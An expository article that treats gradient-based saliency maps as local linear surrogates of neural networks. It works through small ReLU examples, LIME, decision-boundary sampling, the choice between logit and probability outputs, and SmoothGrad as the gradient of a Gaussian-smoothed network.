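# Gradient-based saliency maps as local linear explanations of neural networks

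## What a saliency map shows and what a local explanation is

A saliency map assigns a number to every feature of an input, and the number should indicate how much that feature matters to one output of a machine-learning model. When the input is a photograph, the features are pixels and the map is itself a picture, usually a heat map in which the bright pixels carry the large numbers. When the input is a loan application, the features might be income and debt, and the map is a short table. (Vision scientists also use the term for a picture of where human eyes come to rest, which is a different subject.)

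Many of these maps come from gradients, the derivatives of the model's output. Such a map can be read as a claim that, near this one input, the model behaves much like a linear formula whose coefficients are the numbers in the map. The claim may be false, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Explaining how requires a few definitions and a network small enough to work through by hand.

### From an input to a label

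A neural network is a function that takes a vector x, a list of numbers, and outputs one raw score for each class, called the logit of that class. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The label is the class with the highest score. It omits how much higher that score is, so logits of 2 and 1 give the same label as logits of 20 and 1.

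The network alternates weighted sums with simple non-linear units. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Real networks have thousands or millions of these units, but this example uses one. Suppose a lender's network has two inputs, income x₁ and debt x₂, in some fixed unit. Its logit for "approve" is 2·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1), and its logit for "refuse" is always 1. For an applicant at (2, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 1, so the approve logit is 2 and the label is "approve".

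A partial derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. If the applicant's income rises from 2 to 2.1, the approve logit rises from 2 to 2.2, so the partial derivative for income is 2. For debt it is −4. The gradient is the vector of all the partial derivatives, here (2, −4). Displayed feature by feature, it is the simplest saliency map.

A linear model is a weighted sum plus a constant, w·x + b. With w = (2, −4) and b = 2, it gives 4 − 4 + 2 = 2 for our applicant, the same as the network. Linear models are appealing because each weight has the same meaning everywhere, so an extra unit of income adds 2 for every applicant. In the network, the effect of extra income depends on the applicant. At (2, 2), the linear model gives −2 but the network gives 0, because the sum inside the ReLU is negative and the ReLU therefore outputs 0.

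The linear model works near the applicant and fails further away, so "near" needs a definition. Nearness is usually measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. The distance from our applicant at (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4), for example, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The L2 ball of radius r around an input contains every input at distance r or less, so a ball of radius 0.5 around our applicant has (2.3, 1.4) on its edge and excludes (2, 2). Agreement between the linear model and the network at one point in a ball doesn't guarantee agreement throughout it. Both give 1 at (2.3, 1.4), but at (1.8, 1.45), which is also in the ball, the linear model gives −0.2 and the network gives 0.

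### A simple model in place of a complex one

The linear model in this example is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the network on some region. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation of a classifier at x as a region containing x, paired with a simple classifier meant to approximate the original there. In the paper's interpretation, the region for a gradient-based explanation is implicitly a small L2 ball, and the simple classifier is linear, with coefficients based on the gradient.

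A local explanation depends on both the surrogate and the region where it is meant to match the network. If the region is just the point x, a surrogate can match the network perfectly by repeating its output, which explains nothing. A surrogate that matched the network over the whole input space would make the network unnecessary. Local explanations are useful, if at all, on regions between these extremes, and a heat map alone does not show how large the region is.

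Local explanations are useful mostly because a prediction without a reason is hard to act on or to argue with. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. If the software also lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, she can compare the list with what she knows of medicine and overrule the prediction if necessary. The paper also describes a real classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Its explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier relied on such words.

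*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an existing right to an explanation. Regardless of how courts interpret that article, an explanation that a company owes to a refused applicant must be true of the model used in the decision, not just plausible.

An explanation can be faithful to a network without being true of the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks trained on regression tasks and found that a surrogate could closely match its network's outputs while failing to capture the network's gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases the surrogate predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Similarly, a faithful map of the lender's network describes how the network treats debt but doesn't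 show whether debt predicts default.

### Three origins

Before 2009, the standard tools ranked features by their usefulness over a whole training set. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) wanted to explain each individual prediction, which they thought only decision trees then allowed. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, they defined the "explanation vector" for a two-class problem as the gradient of the model's probability for the positive class, evaluated at the input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the entry's size shows how strongly.

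To test this on drug discovery, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations. It learned from 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and they then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 others. Nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to be toxic had positive gradients, and all five known to detoxify had negative ones. The most telling result was an exception that an average over all compounds would have hidden. Epoxide, a substructure that usually makes a molecule mutagenic, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids containing it, and chemists had known since the 1980s that it doesn't have this effect in steroids.

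This agreement in sign is good evidence that the classifier had learned some real chemistry and that its derivatives reflected it. It is weaker evidence that the linear surrogate is accurate, because a molecule gains or loses substructures in whole units, while a derivative describes infinitesimal changes. The gradient could have the right sign and still poorly predict the effect of adding one epoxide. Baehrens and colleagues also recognized that the gradient is zero where the probability peaks, in the middle of a cluster, even though some features clearly matter there. Second derivatives can help at a peak, but where the probability is flat they are zero too, and the method gives no explanation.

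*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied gradient explanations to deep image classifiers and gave the justification that later work repeats. If the score of class c were linear in the image I, so that S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is highly nonlinear, but near a given image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score at I₀. The saliency map takes the absolute value of each derivative and, in a colour image, keeps the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

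"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested the maps by using them to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest, and got 46.4% error where the winner got 29.9%. That was respectable, since the winner could train on marked object locations and the paper's network had seen only image labels. But the test measures only whether bright pixels tend to fall on the object. The paper did not compare the tangent with the network at any image other than I₀, and it did not state the size of the "neighbourhood" in which the approximation was supposed to hold.

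LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, made the surrogate explicit by fitting one. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and the procedure treats the network as a black box:

1. Redescribe the input in components that a person can follow. A text becomes a set of words, each present or absent; an image becomes a set of patches, each present or greyed out.
2. Make many altered copies by removing components at random, and run the network on every copy.
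3. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and the width σ controls how fast distant copies cease to count.
4. Fit a linear model with at most K components, choosing its coefficients so that the weighted sum of squared differences from the network's outputs is as small as possible.

The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. Because LIME fits the surrogate to data, one can also measure the error of the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a strongly non-linear network may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the input, and suggested estimating the explanation's faithfulness on the altered copies and showing that estimate to the user. A plain gradient is not fitted to data, so it comes with no such estimate.

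Their best-known experiment shows that a local surrogate can help people notice a flawed classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the flaw was large and the researchers had planted it, the result supports using LIME to catch large mistakes but provides little evidence about small ones.

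The width σ is hard to choose. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a version of LIME for tabular data. If the width is large, the surrogate has to capture the model globally, which it cannot do when the model is complicated. If the width is very small, all the copies with appreciable weight look identical after LIME's redescription, and the surrogate becomes a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is itself linear, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the model's partial derivatives. However, a poor choice of parameters can make an important feature vanish from the explanation.

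In *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, Luo, Barut and Jin consider the best linear fit, by squared error, to a model's outputs at random points around an input. As the spread of the points shrinks to zero, the fitted coefficients tend to the gradient, provided the model is smooth enough. Gradient methods are therefore closer to LIME-like methods than the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) suggests. It still classifies them separately because LIME-like methods build a second model, while gradient methods use derivatives the model already has. This distinction is correct about the computation.

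*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear model to the network, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and the measure of error they minimise. The eight include SmoothGrad, which averages gradients under random noise, and integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a reference input.

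### What to ask of any map

If a map is a surrogate with its details left out, the reader has to supply them, starting with which output the map explains. Suppose a second applicant to our lender has income 6.5 and debt 1. The approve logit is now 11 and its gradient is still (2, −4), but the gradient of the approval probability is only about (0.00009, −0.00018), because the probability is already close to 1. A map of the logit therefore shows debt mattering a great deal, while a map of the probability shows almost nothing mattering, and both are correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the trade-off for LIME: logits are the more natural target for a linear model, but they are further from the final decision than probabilities are. The output can also be a difference. Luo and colleagues explain the probability that a handwritten digit is a 9 minus the probability that it is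 a 7, which addresses why the digit is a 9 and not a 7, a different question from why it is a 9. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics, which mean little until they are tied to a question.

A local linear explanation also depends on the region it is meant to cover. Han and colleagues prove that when no linear model matches the network everywhere, a linear explanation that does well on one neighbourhood does badly on some other, so the neighbourhood must be fixed before asking which explanation is best. Günther and colleagues show that if one knows only that a model is differentiable, its gradient at a single point gives no information beyond the prediction, in a sense taken from learning theory. The gradient becomes informative if one also knows that the model has small gradients and low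 curvature, or that the explanation holds throughout a region.

Papers measure a surrogate's error in different ways. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 artificial points within a stated radius and takes the root mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², which is 1 for a perfect surrogate and negative for one that does worse than a constant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define local loss as the share of real data in the region that the surrogate and the network classify differently. A surrogate can do badly on one measure and well on another. At (2, 2), for example, the lender's surrogate misses the approve logit by 2, a large error, but still gets the label right, since −2 and 0 are both below the refuse logit of 1.

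The last question is how large an error to tolerate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave this threshold to the user, who seems to be the only one who could set it. An error of 0.2 in a logit can change the decision for a loan applicant whose two logits differ by 0.1, but not for one whose logits differ by 10.

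## Writing a plain gradient as a linear model on a ball

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation at x as a region R containing x, paired with a classifier g. They state the definition for classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1. It does not require g to be simple or to agree with the network. Simplicity makes g useful to a person, and agreement is measured separately. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction by a rule such as "income above 2 and debt below 1.5", fits the definition directly. The rule defines a box R, and g gives every point in R the label of x.

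A gradient method returns a vector but does not specify the region where it applies, so that region has to come from elsewhere. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret the gradient as a linear classifier on a small L2 ball. They argue for this interpretation but do not prove it. They say that a gradient is by definition a locally linear model, so anyone who offers it as an explanation implicitly offers a linear classifier near x. They leave the radius open and expect it to vary between methods.

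If a function has a derivative at x, the error of its tangent shrinks faster than the distance to x. So for any tolerance, there is a ball around x in which the error is at most that tolerance times the distance, but the ball may have to be extremely small. Using a ball is also a convention, and a cube in which every feature can change by up to the same amount would work as well.

One could instead interpret the gradient without a ball. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) defend gradients as explanations because their meaning is exact. Each entry is a feature's contribution to the rate of change at x, and a rate at a point needs no region. Similarly, Han and colleagues obtain the plain gradient by fitting a linear model to the network's gradients under Gaussian noise and then letting the width of the noise go to zero, which leaves x as the only point in the neighbourhood.

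A rate of change that holds only at one point is of little use to a reader. The function x + 0.001·sin(3000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope at zero is 4. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient at one point is uninformative about functions of this kind, which are nearly linear but may oscillate steeply within a narrow band. Anyone who uses a saliency map to predict the effect of even a slight change is already assuming that the linear model holds on a ball around the input, and should specify that ball.

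### From the map to a formula

Two requirements determine the surrogate g(x′) = w·x′ + b, where x′ is any input near x. If g has the same gradient as the network's output f at x, then w = ∇f(x), the plain gradient. If g also has the same value at x, then b = f(x) − ∇f(x)·x. Together these give

g(x′) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·(x′ − x),

the first-order Taylor expansion that Simonyan and colleagues used for image classifiers.

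A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show what the formula involves. Its score is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1.5),

and its label is positive when the score exceeds 0.5. At x = (1, 1), the first ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1, while the second receives −0.5 and outputs 0. The score is therefore 1 and the label is positive. Small changes to the input leave the second ReLU at zero, so only the first contributes to the gradient, which is (1, 1). The surrogate is

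g(x′) = 1 + (x₁′ − 1) + (x₂′ − 1) = x₁′ + x₂′ − 1.

The surrogate and the network both give 1.1 at (1.2, 0.9). At (2, 1) the second ReLU has switched on, and the surrogate gives 2 while the network gives 1.

The saliency map at (1, 1) consists of two numbers, 1 and 1. A reader also needs the intercept, here −1, to write down the surrogate. To interpret the surrogate, the reader must know the radius of the ball, which output the gradient belongs to, and how error is measured.

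The intercept is the easiest part to recover, because anyone who knows the score at x can calculate it. Han and colleagues point out that matching gradients determines w but not b, and they suggest setting b = f(0), the network's output when every feature is zero. This is correct for a network that is linear everywhere, but matching the value at x is safer. In the example, f(0, 0) is 0, so setting b = f(0) would make the surrogate x₁ + x₂, which gives 2 at (1, 1) where the network gives 1.

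The radius is harder to determine because it depends on how the network behaves away from x. Günther and colleagues propose that the provider of an explanation supplement the gradient with a radius r and a bound δ, such that the gradients at any two points in the ball differ by at most δ times the distance between them. They prove that this explanation is informative about differentiable functions with bounded gradients, while the gradient alone is not, but the provider still has to find values of r and δ for which the bound holds.

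Many published maps omit even the signs of w. Simonyan and colleagues display absolute values, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests maps on networks with planted triggers, uses absolute values for gradient-based methods because their results depended on that choice. In the example, an absolute map of (1, 1) fits four different surrogates, with weights of 1 or −1 on each input, so a reader can't recover the linear model from it. Such a map may still show where to look in a photograph.

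The complete explanation at (1, 1) is that the score equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, with no error, everywhere within distance 0.3 of that point, so a single input in this ball with a different score would refute it.

### A model of the score or a model of the label

That sentence is about the score. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's definition is about the label, and the difference matters more than it seems to.

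The label alone has no useful gradient. It is constant on each side of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label changes, so its derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Gaudel and colleagues observe the same thing in random forests, which average many decision trees and have outputs that are constant in patches. Near any input, a linear fit to such a model has weights of zero, which they call mathematically consistent and useless. A gradient explanation of a classifier therefore needs a score that determines the label. Günther and colleagues define the label as the sign of the score. In the example, the label is the sign of f − 0.5.

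Suppose first that the surrogate models the score. Then the gradient is the only correct choice of weights, however small the ball. If x₁ rises by 0.01 from (1, 1), the score rises by 0.01, and a surrogate predicts this rise only if its weight on x₁ is 1. More generally, suppose the network is linear on a ball of radius r around x, and a surrogate has the right value at x but weights w. Its largest error on the ball is r times the length of w − (1, 1). This error shrinks with the ball, but it is zero only when w is the gradient, (1, 1).

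Now suppose that the surrogate is a classifier. The boundary nearest to (1, 1) is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and the closest point on it is (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of 0.354. A ball of radius 0.3 does not reach it. The score never falls below 0.57 in that ball, so every input there has a positive label. The gradient's surrogate labels them all correctly, and so does this one:

g(x′) = 3 − x₁′ − x₂′.

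The reversed surrogate also equals 1 at (1, 1) and stays above 0.57 throughout the ball. Its map is (−1, −1), which gets the direction of both effects wrong, yet its local loss, the share of inputs that it labels differently from the network, is zero. A surrogate with weights (1, −1) and intercept 1 also has zero loss, as does a positive constant, whose map is blank. Any weights give zero loss if the intercept is large enough. Comparing scores instead of labels distinguishes the surrogates. At (1.2, 1.2), the network gives 1.4 and the reversed surrogate gives 0.6.

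If every input in a ball has the same label, the labels do not test the gradient's direction. This poses a problem for reading the gradient as a linear model on a small ball, because shrinking the ball makes a linear model of the score more accurate but also removes the inputs that could show a linear classifier to be wrong.

A somewhat larger ball does not solve the problem either. At radius 0.5, the largest at which the surrogate still matches the score exactly, the boundary cuts off a sliver with 9% of the ball's area. If the data are spread evenly, a classifier that always predicts "positive" has a local loss of 0.09, and a user who tolerates 10% error would accept it. More features make this worse. With 100 features and a flat boundary whose distance from the center is the same fraction of the radius, the sliver holds less than a trillionth of the ball's volume.

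Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mention an alternative for regression, the mean squared difference between the surrogate and the network. Applied to a classifier's score, this measure would again test the surrogate's direction. But computing it requires the scores, which a company that reports only its decisions does not provide.

### Moving the ball to the decision boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, keep the label and move the ball. Their reasoning is that a surrogate for a decision should approximate the boundary that matters for that decision, so the inputs used to fit it must include both labels, and sampling around x does not guarantee this. Their procedure has three steps:

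1. Draw random inputs in spheres of growing radius around x until one has a different label from x. This input lies close to the nearest part of the boundary.
2. Draw inputs evenly from a ball around that boundary point, and ask the classifier for the label of each.
3. Fit the surrogate to those labels.

In the example, the search ends near (0.75, 0.75). A ball of radius 0.3 centred there is half positive and half negative, and the best linear classifier has equal positive weights on the two inputs. A surrogate with weights (−1, −1) or (1, −1) now mislabels at least half the ball, whatever its intercept. The labels still don't determine the size of the weights, since (10, 10) with a suitable intercept gives the same decision boundary as (1, 1).

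Laugel and colleagues compared their method with LIME on random forests trained on four public datasets. They measured how well each surrogate separated the forest's two labels in a small ball around x, using AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average AUC rose from 0.67 with LIME to 0.85 with their method on credit-card defaults, and from 0.86 to 0.96 on breast cancer. Narrowing LIME's kernel, with a width tuned to each dataset, reached only 0.70 and 0.87, so most of the gain came from moving the samples. A random forest has no usable gradient, so the experiment could not include plain gradients and is relevant to them only by analogy. The measure also needs both labels in the ball, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsuitable when the radius is too small to reach the boundary.

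The method's drawback is that the surrogate no longer describes the network at x. The ball around (0.75, 0.75) does not contain (1, 1), so the pair fails Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's definition, which requires R to contain the explained input. This matters little here because the network is linear all the way from (1, 1) to the boundary. At (0.4, 0.4), however, both ReLUs output zero and the gradient is (0, 0), while the surrogate at the boundary still has weights in the direction (1, 1). The blank map correctly shows that no small change to either input alters the score. The boundary surrogate is also correct, but it describes inputs half a unit away. A refused loan applicant would probably want the boundary surrogate, and an engineer checking the network's sensitivity would want the gradient.

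The boundary is also hard to find. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, define a saliency map as the gradient at the closest input with a different label. Finding that input exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. They therefore approximate it with the search methods that attackers use to fool classifiers. Their map describes only one segment of the boundary, and many others may be nearby.

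Their measurements suggest that the choice of location can matter a great deal. In a standard network for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the gradient at x and the gradient at the boundary were a Euclidean distance of 8.48 apart. In a network trained to keep its label under small adversarial changes to the image, they were 0.41 apart. Part of that drop may come from shorter gradients in the second network, since the distances are not divided by the gradients' length. Wang and colleagues also explain how a plain gradient can mislead about the boundary. It is perpendicular to the boundary the network would have if it continued to behave as it does at x. If a ReLU switches on or off between x and that boundary, the boundary may not exist.

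Some methods try to cover both x and the decision boundary. According to *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019), an explanation of what would change a decision needs a neighbourhood that extends from x to the nearest points of the boundary. *ABLE* (2025) keeps an L2 ball of stated radius around x, but fits its linear classifier to pairs of inputs that bracket the boundary instead of to random samples. Both methods put x back in the region, but they need a linear model to be accurate over a longer distance.

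An older variant keeps the score but changes the point of expansion. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) expands the function around a root, an input where the score is zero, and leaves the choice of root open. If the example's score is f − 0.5, then (0.75, 0.75) is a root. Each input contributes its weight times its distance from the root, 1 × 0.25, and the two contributions add up to 0.5, the score at (1, 1). These contributions divide up the score, while the gradient gives its rate of change.

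### Which output to differentiate

Most classifiers have a logit for every class, and most gradient maps use the logit of one class. To put the example in this form, let the positive logit be f and the negative logit be the constant 0.5, which leaves the labels unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single logit in such a classifier depends on something that has no effect on the classifier's decisions.

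Any differentiable function h of the input can be added to every logit without changing the network's probabilities, because the factor exp(h) appears in both the numerator and denominator of the softmax and cancels. The label and the training loss are therefore unchanged too, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of h. With h = 3x₂ − x₁, the positive logit's map at (1, 1) goes from (1, 1) to (0, 4), so the first input appears not to matter. With h = −f, the positive logit becomes zero everywhere, so its map is blank at every input.

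*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. After an alteration to the network that preserved its output probabilities, heat maps computed from the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner of the image regardless of its class, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. The maps were of the network's last convolutional layer rather than of pixels, but the cancellation is the same.

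Srinivas and Fleuret go a little too far in concluding that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. The surrogate for a logit still accurately models that logit, whatever h someone has added. However, the inference from the logit to the decision fails, and most readers of a saliency map make that inference.

Logit gradients often highlight the object in a photograph, even though they can be arbitrary. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that a logit also acts as an unnormalised log-density, which means that, apart from a constant, it estimates how probable the image is among images of its class. Its gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical of the class. To test this, they trained an image classifier with an extra term that pushed the implied density closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured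 and did better as explanations, while training that worsened the match had the opposite effect. The extra term lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main experiment. If the hypothesis is right, a logit map of a dog partly shows what makes a picture look like a dog, which may not be what distinguishes a dog from a wolf.

Two kinds of output avoid the problem. The first is the difference between two logits, where h cancels because it appears in both. In the example, this difference is f − 0.5, and its gradient is (1, 1) for every choice of h. The difference also works well when the surrogate is read as a classifier, because it is zero exactly on the boundary between the two classes.

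A log-probability avoids it by comparing one class with all the others. Its gradient is

∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where z_c is the logit of class c and the sum is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities pᵢ. Adding h increases both terms by ∇h, because the probabilities sum to 1. At (1, 1) the positive class has probability 0.62, so the gradient of its log-probability is (0.38, 0.38). The gradient of the probability itself is 0.62 times as large, (0.24, 0.24). At any single input, then, the two maps differ only in scale and look identical once a program has adjusted their brightness.

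This explains a result that *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reports without explaining. Replacing probabilities with log-probabilities made a barely visible difference in Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one input. In the paper's example, it made a visible difference in a method that collects gradients at many inputs along a path, where the probability, and so the scale, changes from point to point.

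Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities because training adjusts the network through them. For a correctly labelled example the loss is −log p_c, so the gradient of that one probability captures an input's whole effect on the loss, while the gradient of one logit does not. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and the plain gradient is one of these. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p_c times the gradient of the logit difference, so it fades as the network becomes confident. The same fading left the lender's second applicant with an almost blank probability map. Taking the logarithm would not fix that map, but using the logit difference would, because its gradient is not scaled by 1 − p_c.

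There are also reasons to use single logits. When Simonyan and colleagues synthesised images that a network would strongly assign to a class, they maximised the logit because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* found that gradient-based methods located the relevant part of the image better with logits than with probabilities, and that their performance varied considerably between the two. It also found that attribution methods in general do not distinguish clearly between these outputs. Better location helps someone searching an image, but it is not evidence that the surrogate predicts the label.

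To explain a network's decision, it is usually best to differentiate the logit difference between the chosen class and the runner-up. The drawback is that someone has to choose the comparison class. A network with 1,000 classes has 999 such differences for each label, and the features that separate a husky from a wolf may be very different from those that separate a husky from a sofa.

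## SmoothGrad: the average gradient under random noise

A plain gradient describes the network at a single input, and in an image classifier it can change sharply even when the change to the image is too small to see. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov and colleagues (2017) gradually added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a whole photograph and tracked the partial derivatives for one pixel. The final image looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues concluded that the average gradient over nearby inputs would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one of them.

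Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every feature of every copy.
3. Compute the gradient of the chosen class's score at each copy.
4. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* expresses the noise's standard deviation σ as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. It recommends 10% to 20%, so for pixels between 0 and 1, σ is between 0.1 and 0.2. It reports little further change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. This fits the fact that random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. Averaging 50 copies removes about 86% of the random error in a single gradient, and averaging 100 removes 90%.

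For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues display absolute values, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign. The linear model's coefficients are the averages of the signed gradients, so any absolute values should be taken after averaging, because an average of absolute values can be large for a feature whose effects cancel out across the noisy copies.

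Both recommendations are based on how the maps look. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's highlights stayed on the object more consistently than those of plain gradients. They had no ground truth for comparison, and they acknowledged that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. A clean picture at σ = 0.15 doesn't show that the map predicts the network's behaviour. Checking that requires the linear model behind the map.

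### The gradient of a smoothed network

Let ε stand for the noise. With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad's map is the expected gradient E[∇f(x + ε)]. Now define a smoothed network by its average output over the noisy copies:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

This operation is a convolution of the network with a Gaussian. It replaces each output with a weighted average of the outputs around it, and the weights follow a bell curve. If x moves slightly, every noisy copy moves by the same amount, so the average output changes at the average of the copies' rates of change:

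∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad's map is therefore the plain gradient of f_σ, which is a different function from the network. The identity holds for ReLU networks because their outputs have kinks but no jumps.

We can compute the average gradient exactly for the two-ReLU example from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1.5). Each ReLU contributes to the gradient only in the noisy copies where it is on. When noise is added at (1, 1), the first ReLU stays on with probability Φ(0.71/σ) and the second turns on with probability Φ(−0.5/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The average derivative for x₁ is the first probability minus twice the second, and the average derivative for x₂ is the first probability.

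| σ | First ReLU on | Second ReLU on | Average gradient at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 0.5 | 92% | 16% | (0.60, 0.92) |
| 1 | 76% | 31% | (0.14, 0.76) |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | (−0.16, 0.64) |

The second ReLU causes most of the change. It is off at (1, 1), so it doesn't affect the plain gradient, but at σ = 0.5 it is on in 16% of the copies and subtracts 2 from the derivative for x₁ in each. That lowers the x₁ entry of the average by 0.32. The first ReLU switches off in 8% of the copies, which lowers both entries by 0.08. Almost no copy has a gradient close to the average, (0.60, 0.92). About 76% have (1, 1), 16% have (−1, 1) and 8% have (0, 0).

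As σ shrinks to zero, the two probabilities go to 1 and 0, and the average approaches the plain gradient, (1, 1). The same happens for any ReLU network at any input that is not on a kink. On a kink, the limit is an average of the gradients on the different sides. At (1.5, 1), for example, the second ReLU is on in half the copies no matter how small σ is, so the limit is (0, 1), while software that sets a ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 gives (1, 1) as the plain gradient.

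### Two fits with the same coefficients

The smoothed network is still not a linear model, but two ways of obtaining one give the same coefficients.

The simpler way, which Han and colleagues use, is to match gradients. A linear model w·x + b has gradient w everywhere, so one can choose w to minimise the gradient-matching loss

E‖∇f(x + ε) − w‖²,

the average squared distance between the network's gradient and the surrogate's. The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean. The best w is therefore E[∇f(x + ε)], which is SmoothGrad.

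The other way is to match outputs, as LIME does. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, define a variant called C-LIME, for "continuous LIME". It keeps the original features instead of redescribing them as present or absent, draws Gaussian noise around x, gives every copy the same weight, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. Writing a for the noisy copy x + ε, the task is to minimise

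E[(f(a) − w·a − b)²].

Setting the derivative for b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x. Substituting this into the equation for w gives

w = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²,

where the covariance has one entry per feature and measures how closely that feature and the output vary together across the copies. No gradient appears in this formula. Stein's identity, a standard result about Gaussian variables, brings one in:

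cov(a, f(a)) = σ²·E[∇f(a)].

With one feature, the identity follows from integration by parts. The Gaussian density p(z) has derivative −(z/σ²)·p(z), so the integral of z·f(x + z)·p(z) equals −σ² times the integral of f(x + z)·p′(z). Moving the derivative from p to f turns this into σ² times the average of f′. Dividing by σ² gives w = E[∇f(a)], so C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected coefficients.

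C-LIME also supplies the intercept that gradient matching leaves open. Its surrogate passes through the average output f_σ(x) at x, and not through f(x). At σ = 0.5, the example's average output at (1, 1) is 0.94, so the surrogate is

g(x′) = 0.94 + 0.60·(x₁′ − 1) + 0.92·(x₂′ − 1).

On the noisy inputs used to fit it, this model has a root mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the tangent from the previous section. At (2, 1), the fitted model is too high by 0.55 and the tangent by 1. Within 0.3 of (1, 1), however, the tangent is exact, while the fitted model is off by 0.06 at the centre and by up to 0.18 elsewhere in that region. The tangent is therefore better for estimating the effect of a slight change, and SmoothGrad is better for changes of around 0.5 per feature.

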